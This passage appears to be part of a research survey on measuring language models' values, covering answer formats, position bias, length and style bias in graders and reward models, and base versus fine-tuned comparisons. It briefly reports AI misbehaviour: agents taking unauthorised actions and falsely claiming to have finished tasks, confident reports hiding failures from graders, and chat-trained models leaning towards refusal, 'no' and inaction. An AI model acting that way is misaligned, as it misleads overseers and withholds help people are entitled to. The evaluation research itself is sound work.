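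Newer assistants can vary even less in how they begin a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma 4 31B on maths problems, forcing replies to begin with less and less probable tokens. The base model's accuracy fell from 70% with its most probable first token to 55% with its twentieth most probable. The assistant gave one first token a probability of 0.995, but its accuracy hardly depended on which one it used, so its first-token probabilities mostly reflected phrasing. The effect may be smaller on multiple-choice tests, because a request for a single letter constrains the first token more than a maths problem does.

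*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight answer formats on ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The models predicted how particular people had answered political surveys. Each question appeared in four versions, with the options written out or behind labels, and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how closely a model's answers agreed across the four versions, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

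| Format | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token after the words "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First token, with only valid answers allowed | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Generated choice from a fixed list | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Written reasoning, then a generated choice | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Free text, which the same model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

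Generating a choice from a fixed list worked almost as well as free text, so most of the instability came from relying on the first token rather than from the fixed list. Starting the reply for the model helped only a little here. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes that remedy for questions with right answers. The models were predicting other people's answers, and Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to tests of a model's own values. But Shen and colleagues, whose work *GYROval* summarises, gave ten models the World Values Survey and found that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each complete answer was the most robust method.

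### Forced and open answers to political questions

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four levels of agreement with each, and none is neutral. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts that forced models to choose one of the four. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the propositions.

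In 95 of 100 invalid replies examined, the model said that it could not hold an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. Another 63 argued both sides, and 22 argued for one side. The test cannot record most of these positions.

In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-4 classified the stances, matching human labels on at least 99% of a 200-reply sample. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in open text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

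This one-way pattern suggests an output habit. If the open format had let the models express their views more accurately, some answers would probably have moved the other way. The models may have tended to agree in multiple choice, to disagree in writing, or both. Reversing the propositions in both formats would separate these explanations. The experiment also changed the task, from giving an opinion to writing a blog post, and Trhlik and colleagues later found that changing the writing task alone can shift preferences.

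The open answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Across ten wordings, Mistral took both sides on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13, compared with 14 and 23 in multiple choice. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the settings where people will use them, and limiting claims about the models' values to those settings.

Researchers still use the forced format. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different political questionnaires. That evidence is weaker if the questionnaires share an agree/disagree format, because a single output habit could produce the same lean on all of them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses an agreement scale for comparisons but adds open-ended answers in part of its experiment, because a tendency to agree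 could distort answers on the scale.

The effect of letting models answer freely is hard to predict. According to *GYROval*, Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment effects when models could do so, while Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across open and closed formats. An evaluator who wants to generalise from one format to the other should test some of the questions in both.

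### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

A smaller change is to keep the closed options and add neutral ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues tested how this affects the match between the values a model states and the choices it makes. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing each pair from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each was chosen. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then correlated the two rankings, leaving out all neutral answers. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

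| Where the model could answer "equal" or "depends" | Correlation between stated values and choices |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when comparing values | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| When comparing values and in the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore appear to act on its stated values or ignore them, depending on the options it receives. The last row is not good evidence of inconsistency, though, because many models gave neutral answers to most dilemmas, so the few remaining choices determined the whole ranking. The higher correlations are also based on reduced data, since models gave neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the value comparisons.

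A neutral answer could be a real position, since whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case. The rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.7 also suggests that the model was neutral mainly where its preference was weak. If it had given neutral answers at random, leaving them out would have made the ranking noisier and probably lowered the correlation.

Alternatively, the new options may have changed the remaining answers. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third portfolio could shift how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. To check, an evaluator can take the forced answers and leave out only the pairs on which the model gave a neutral answer when allowed to. If the correlation rises as much as before, removing the weak comparisons explains the gain.

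Some neutrality also seems to be a trained habit of hedging. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly kept choosing a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers almost every time. A model that is neutral about nearly everything is probably not responding to the details of each case. The invalid replies to the Political Compass Test also suggest a habit of hedging. Of the 100 replies, 95 disclaimed any opinion and 22 argued for one side, so at least 17 did both.

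Both explanations are probably right for different models, and an evaluator can test which one fits a given model:

- Include some lopsided choices, such as a life against a minor inconvenience. A model that answers "depends" to these is hedging.
- Ask what the answer depends on, then add that fact to the question. A model with a conditional view should now choose.
- Remove the neutral options and ask in both orders. An indifferent model should split its answers or follow the order of the options, whereas a hedging model may keep choosing the same course of action.
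- Move and relabel the neutral options, since a model can have a position or label bias towards them too.

A report that includes a ranking should also give the rate of neutral answers. If it omits neutral answers without saying so, a model with a few firm preferences looks the same as one with many.

### Free text with a separate transcriber

Huang removed the answer options in one part of the moral-dilemma study. The model read a story and its two possible courses of action, then said in its own words what it would do. A second model, the transcriber, recorded which course, if either, the model had committed to, without judging which was right. Refusals had a separate code.

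This produced 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations. Transcribers from two model families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the replies. The prompt called for a decision and offered no neutral answer, which may help explain why these models hedged much less than those in *Mind the Gap*.

Because the method moves the risk of bias to the transcriber, Huang checked that step in several ways:

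- The two transcribers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed at all. They never assigned a reply to opposite courses, in 22,471 cases where both saw a commitment.
- Swapping the order of the transcriber's options reversed none of 2,257 decisions, and replacing its labels with neutral ones reversed none of 1,123.
- Huang also coded 120 difficult replies without seeing the transcribers' labels. Where both saw a commitment, Huang and the Claude transcriber agreed on its direction every time, and Huang and the GPT transcriber disagreed once. They agreed less often on whether there was a commitment, 88% of the time with Claude and 78% with GPT.

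It is therefore easy to transcribe which way a committed reply goes, but harder to tell a hesitant decision from no decision. An evaluator should keep "no clear commitment" as a possible result rather than make the transcriber choose. Only one person did the human check, and one of the transcribers came from the same developer as some of the models under test, so a new study should add its own human coders.

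These checks show that the transcribers read the replies correctly, but not that the replies reflect a stable judgement. Comparing formats provides some evidence of that. Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings, and correlated equally well with the yes/no answers after balancing. A high correlation shows that a model ranks the dilemmas similarly in both formats, but it could persist even if free text moved every answer somewhat towards the same course. An evaluator who also needs to know how far a model leans towards one course overall should compare the averages too. The order in which the prompt describes the two courses may also affect the answer, so it is worth testing both orders.

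### What reasoning does to position bias

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning removes position bias on MMLU. They placed the correct answer at A for every question, then did the same for B, C and D, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step".

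| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The instruction reduced the gap in most models, but it left GPT-5.2's unchanged and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased. That holds for the Qwen models when they reason step by step, but when they answer directly, the largest had a wider gap than the 8-billion-parameter one.

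Results in English did not always carry over to other languages. With step-by-step prompting, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3 32B in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. Li and colleagues describe models with a built-in reasoning mode as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested that mode only in two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove.

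Part of the reduction in position bias may come from higher accuracy, which hides the bias. Value questions have no correct answers, so reasoning first may not reduce position bias on them as much as it appears to on MMLU.

Position can also affect the reasoning itself. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and a version with a planted flaw, and models often chose the sound design in only one of the two orders. In these cases, more than 86% of the more capable models' explanations identified the flaw. The order therefore seems to have affected whether a model noticed the flaw, and a good explanation in one order did not guarantee the same choice in the other. Even when models chose correctly in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second.

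### Which habits survive reasoning

Huang's crossed questions can show which habits reasoning changes. The largest biases shrank. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5's ordinary flip result went from −0.91 to −0.22 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. Other models changed less, or in ways that the ordinary flip result does not reveal:

- In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the pull towards the last option from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the pull towards the word "no" at about −0.15.
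- In GPT-5.6-Luna, the flip result stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning level, while verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22.
- In GPT-5.4-mini, the flip result rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

The Sonnet 4.6 result is less certain than it looks, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning data about two weeks after the rest. In a separate comparison without reasoning, a similar order effect in the same model roughly halved between June and August, even though the model's identifier stayed the same.

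Reasoning can also change the model's judgement. On one medical dilemma, GPT-5.4-mini's graded ratings favoured the rule without reasoning (a stance of −0.32) and the greater good at high reasoning effort (+0.67). Opus 5's stances moved by only 0.06 on average. When a model's answers change with reasoning, the evaluator has to check whether a habit has weakened or the model has reached a different conclusion, and can't assume that either set of answers is the true one.

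### Requested reasoning that the model does not use

Asking a model to reason does not guarantee that it will. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of Huang's calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and GPT-5.6-Luna on 60.5%. With a budget of about 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. An evaluator who compared Sonnet 5 with reasoning off and at low effort might conclude that reasoning has no effect, only because the two conditions were nearly identical.

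The amount of reasoning can also change without notice. On matched questions at the same low setting, Sonnet 4.6's reasoning fell from 279 characters in June to none in August. Evaluators should therefore record the date, the requested setting and the reasoning tokens used for every call.

Sorting the calls by whether the model reasoned does not solve the problem, because a model may reason mainly on the harder dilemmas. It is better to raise the reasoning setting until the model reasons on nearly every call, or to require a written explanation before the answer. However, written reasoning does not guarantee better answers. When Ahnert and colleagues had models predict survey responses, it did not consistently bring the predictions closer to the human responses.

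### Choosing a format

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable format | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers a base model finds likely | Answer probabilities | Total probability of the valid answers |
| What an assistant judges right | Free-text decision with a transcriber, or ratings of both courses | A second transcriber, and the order of the courses |
| How strongly it prefers one option | Repeated generated choices in both orders | Order effect and position lock |
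| Whether it has a preference at all | The same choice with and without neutral options | Neutral answers to lopsided choices |
| What it will do in a product | The product's own prompts, answer format and reasoning setting | Refusals and reasoning tokens used |

A free-text answer takes at least two model calls and far more computing than a single letter. For a large test, an evaluator can collect free-text answers to a sample of the questions, including some where the model is nearly undecided, and use generated choices for the rest. If the answers in the two formats differ on the sample, the evaluator can't use the generated choices as a substitute for the model's stated decisions.

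## Removing the influence of length and style from graded answers

To transcribe a free-text reply, a second model only has to identify the course of action the reply commits to. Many alignment tests also measure how safe, honest or helpful a reply is, so a grader has to score it. The grader may be a person, a language model, or a reward model, which gives each reply a number predicting how much people would like it. If the grader favours long, well-formatted or apologetic replies, training that changes only a model's style can raise its score and look like an improvement in its values.

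In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether an apology affects how model judges grade safety, using replies to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They added an apology to the start of each reply and left the rest unchanged, so a reply that went on to supply ten conspiracy-theory tweets was as harmful as before. They then asked 11 judges which version was safer, and the right answer was "tie". Nine judges chose the version with the apology more often than the one without it, by margins ranging from 39 points to 97 points, the latter for GPT-4 Turbo. One judge, Command R, chose it less often, by 49 points.

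These effects were smaller when the two replies came from different models and so differed in content. Adding the apology to one model's replies then changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29 points. Making replies longer without changing their meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more robust. Agreement with human raters is not enough to show that they are, because if most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with the humans.

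*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of style: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models and three judge models chose between two versions of a reply, one with more of the feature. People compared 100 pairs for each feature. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations; random choices would conflict in 50%. For reward models, the conflict rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The judge models chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

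Some of these preferences may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from that data, annotators chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one reply was structured, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. On the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models may therefore have amplified weak patterns in the data, although these correlations alone don't prove it.

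### Order effects in comparisons and rubrics

An evaluator can correct for position bias in a judge's comparisons by averaging the results over both orders of the two answers, or by fitting a paired-comparison model with an order term. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found in more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on length. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, swap the answers and their labels separately, then fit a curve that converts the judge's probabilities into ones that agree across the arrangements. A curve that always returned 0.5 would meet that goal without separating good answers from bad ones, so the fit also rewards curves that distinguish between the two answers.

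The order of the rubric can still affect a judge that scores a single answer. Besides reordering the possible scores, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reordered criteria such as coherence, fluency and relevance in prompts where the judge scored several at once. The order made a significant difference in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and changed a criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 on a five-point scale.

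These effects can change which answer wins. Averaging over ten balanced orders of the scores, instead of using the usual order, changed the top answer on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because whole-number scoring often gives two answers the same score.

Averaging over a few different orders removes most of the judge's position preference. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the gain in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but giving it a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the position preference by about a third.

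### Holding length and formatting fixed

Regression can estimate how much length affects a grader and remove that effect from the result. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed this correction for AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model. They fit

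P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ ),

where σ is the logistic curve and θ is the model's advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

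Suppose that φ is 1 and an answer is longer than the baseline's by s. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76. If the fitted chance of winning is 0.62, its log-odds are 0.49. Removing the length term leaves 0.49 − 0.76 = −0.27, a chance of 0.43, so the adjustment moves the model from ahead of the baseline to behind it.

The adjustment moved some models a long way in the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers just over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. Some open models whose answers were longer than the baseline's fell eight places. The test also became harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correlation between the test's rankings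 and those from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to the short length of the cut answers and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ, the length coefficient, reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

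### Style control and model rankings

People favour long answers as well. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression behind the rankings. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. Controlling for all four moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

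The leaderboard, now called Arena, later extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for emoji and for positive or negative tone. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more terms added in May for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other corrects for an advantage to models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

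Style control also changed the top rankings on a more recent leaderboard. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

These leaderboards rank models by general preference, so changes in their rankings don't show how much style affects rankings on alignment. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index based on failures in real agent sessions, such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. The announcement mentions no adjustment for style. Length may matter less when the score counts failures instead of votes, though a confident report could still hide a failure from the grader. The closest evidence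 on alignment rankings comes from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons, where an apology added up to 15 points and could have reversed the order of two similar models.

### When a better answer is longer

Holding length fixed also removes any quality differences that track length. If a careful answer is longer because it contains a necessary warning, part of the credit for the warning goes into the length term. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable way for the model to affect the score, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't account for length and quality rising together. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites one analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, and another in which GPT-4 judges preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

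Scale AI's control for loading time has the same limitation. It moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Users may have mistaken a long wait for careful thought, as Scale AI suggests, but the extra thinking may also have improved some answers, in which case the control removed part of a real advantage.

A matched rewrite can separate length from quality. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines that interact dangerously. This table gives invented scores from two graders, one that rewards warning the user about the interaction and one that rewards length.

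| Answer | Grader that rewards the warning | Grader that rewards length |
|---|---|---|
| Short, without the warning | 6 | 6 |
| Long, with the warning | 8 | 8 |
| Long, with padding instead of the warning | 6 | 8 |
| Short, with the warning | 8 | 6 |

If models only write the short answer without the warning and the long answer with it, the graders' scores are identical, and no regression on those scores can tell the graders apart. The evaluator has to create the other two answers by padding the short one and condensing the long one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval's length correction needs both long and short answers from every model but doesn't check for them, so it suggests prompting models for both where necessary.

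*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on padded and truncated answers. Three of them preferred padded answers to the originals, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. They also chose complete answers over truncated ones 88–100% of the time. The truncation result alone could reflect a preference for length or for completeness, but the padding result showed that length had a separate effect. A Claude judge slightly disfavored padding (−0.12) but still chose the complete answer 96% of the time, so a length correction designed for the other three would have been wrong for it.

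### Rewriting answers to isolate or remove style

Rewriting an answer often changes more than the evaluator intends. If a language model lengthens an answer and also corrects its spelling, comparing the result with the original mixes the effects of length and spelling. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each reply twice, once to add the feature being studied and once more to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Because the model produced both, incidental changes such as corrected spelling should appear in both and largely cancel out.

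An evaluator can also rewrite every answer into one style before grading. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) proposes a test of this approach on models that decide what remedy a complaint deserves. GPT-4o mini rewrites 500 complaints, each written in 36 ways, into plain, neutral language while preserving every fact and request, and how strongly and certainly the writer expressed them. Another arm rewrites each complaint in three styles and averages the decisions, so the result depends less on any single style.

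The design also checks whether rewriting makes the decisions less sensitive to the facts. It uses versions of the complaints with stronger and weaker facts, and calculates

retention = (difference in decisions after rewriting) / (difference in decisions before rewriting).

If stronger facts raised the remedy by 1.2 levels before rewriting and by 0.9 after it, retention would be 0.75, meaning that rewriting had removed a quarter of the sensitivity to facts. An evaluator of graded answers could run the same check with pairs that differ in a fact relevant to safety. The rewrite should also preserve any feature the test is meant to measure, such as flattery in a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a confident tone in a test of whether a model admits uncertainty.

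### Training a reward model on counterfactual pairs

Developers can retrain a reward model on pairs of replies that differ in one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took human comparisons in which neither reply had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected reply, and trained reward models to keep preferring the other one. The average rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

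Results for individual features varied widely around the average. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before training, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. The new examples always put the feature in the losing reply, which pushed the models further from human preferences on lists and flattery. A developer should therefore compare the reward model's choices with people's before deciding which features to train against.

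### Removing a bias direction from a reward model

Biases in reward models affect evaluation as well as training. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes a ranking, introduced in July, that uses reward models based on millions of user preferences. An evaluator with access to a reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the reward, can try to remove a bias without retraining the model.

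Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. To find a direction for length, they averaged the final-layer activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the result to a length of one. If h is the list of activations for a new answer and p is this direction, the corrected activations are

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

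The product p·h measures how far the answer's activations lie along the length direction. With α = 1, the correction completely removes the component along that direction, which Fein and colleagues call nulling.

Suppose a reward model has only two activations, one for length and one for quality, and computes its reward as the quality activation plus half the length activation. A long answer with length 3 and quality 2 gets 3.5, and a better, concise answer with length 1 and quality 2.5 gets 3.0. Nulling sets the length activation to zero, so the rewards become 2.0 and 2.5, and the better answer scores higher. In a real reward model, the length direction may also carry information about quality, which nulling would remove too.

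Fein and colleagues tested length bias on school maths problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. An older reward model gave verbose answers higher scores. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, gave verbose answers lower scores and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Nulling reduced both errors. On a broader benchmark, it reduced the older model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

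The method also worked for some other biases. Before correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Nulling reduced this penalty in all five models and clearly reduced position bias in three. Nulling all three directions (length, uncertainty and position) lowered average accuracy on the broader benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

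Full nulling sometimes removed useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers, then measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Full nulling raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. An evaluator should therefore choose the nulling strength α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

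Flattery was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own. The reward models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24–63% of cases. Nulling could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems, which suggests that the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with the direction for correctness.

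The reward models also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant to linear correction too. This bias could distort comparisons between models from different developers even after the evaluator controls for length and formatting. Combining graders from several developers may help, but only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that juries of several judges were more robust than single judges and agreed more closely with people, but even the best juries were still sensitive to style.

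## Comparing answers with the base model and with internal states

A common explanation for an output habit is that fine-tuning introduced it. If so, the base model should lack the habit, and its answers might be closer to the underlying disposition. An evaluator can test this by asking the base and fine-tuned models the same questions. With access to the model's internal states, the evaluator can also check whether the model represents something that its answers don't reflect. Both methods usually require the model's weights, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models.

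### Setting up the comparison

Both versions need the same prompt. Assistants normally receive questions in a chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. Base models have not learned to use these markers. If the assistant gets the template and the base model gets plain text, the evaluator can't tell the effect of training from the effect of the format. It is better to give both versions a plain question followed by "Answer:", and to test the assistant with its template separately.

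The evaluator should then check the answer mass, which is the total probability the model gives to the answer words, because a base model may continue the prompt with something other than an answer. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and excluded from the statistical comparisons any condition in which a model's answer mass was below 30%. This limit is lenient because up to 70% of the probability can still go to other continuations.

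An assistant goes through several stages of training, so comparing it with the base model doesn't show which stage caused a difference. A few open models, such as OLMo and Apertus, come with published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage. Checkpoints can show whether a habit appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate example conversations, or during later training on preferences and rewards.

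The comparison needs each version's stance as well as its habit. Suppose a base model says "yes" half the time both to "Do you approve of the plan?" and to "Do you oppose the plan?", while its chat version says "yes" 20% of the time to each. The flip-pair formulas give a habit of 0 for the base model and −0.6 for the chat version, but a stance of 0 for both. The base model may show no habit only because it is guessing, so the difference in habit is not clear evidence that chat training caused the habit.

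### Chatbot training and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that chatbot training introduces a bias towards "no". The researchers first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several language models. Thirteen were moral dilemmas and nine set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most models also leaned towards "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question.

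Both findings held in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from the forum site Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. The models also strongly preferred inaction. On questions about helping others, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant acting and 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

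To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. They conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. The Centaur result strengthens the argument because it shows that fine-tuning on other data need not produce these biases.

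The result covers only one model family. Lee and colleagues point out that the work used only 13 paired scenarios, but they tested their own larger set on assistants, so it doesn't settle the question. A base model that answers almost evenly would show neither bias, and base models did answer that way in the census experiment. Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour had caused the biases. That may be true, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effect of users' ratings from that of the example conversations.

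Nor does chatbot training always produce a preference for "no", since some of the assistants that Huang tested leaned towards "yes".

### How much depends on pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and the framing effect. They measured each by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt containing something that might bias it. For anchoring, the second prompt begins by asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget. Scores run from −1 to +1, and 0 means no bias. A constant preference for one answer largely cancels out because it affects the answers to both prompts.

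In two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three biases were close to zero before fine-tuning and mostly much larger afterwards:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect (overvaluing sure outcomes) | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

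The table can't show why the first two biases went in opposite directions, because the models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model on each dataset, a design they call cross-tuning. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, since chance differences in training also changed the scores. If the fine-tuning data determined the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whichever base model they came from.

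Models resembled each other more when they shared a base model than when they shared fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model and 0.028 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data. On the certainty effect and belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo-based models kept negative scores and most T5-based models kept positive ones, even after their fine-tuning data was swapped. Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned by other developers also grouped by base model.

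Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but the evidence supports a narrower claim, that the base model influences which biases appear after fine-tuning and in which direction. Even grouping by base model separated the models only weakly, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. The near-zero scores before fine-tuning are also compatible with Cheung and colleagues' finding, because fine-tuning may bring out a tendency whose direction depends on the base model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the same fine-tuning data will give two base models the same habit.

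*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the chat versions of Llama 2, which had preference training, generally reacted less than the base models to changes in survey questions that influence people, but more to typing errors. The study used 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to shift people's answers, such as a leading question that begins "Wouldn't you agree", and others only in typing errors that don't affect people. Where both versions reacted significantly to the errors, the chat version's reaction was larger in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average.

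A habit of choosing a particular answer letter may have contributed to some of these results. For questions that contrasted "allow" with "forbid", Tjuatja and colleagues compared how often a model chose B under one wording with how often it chose A under the other. A model that always chose A would therefore appear to react strongly to the wording.

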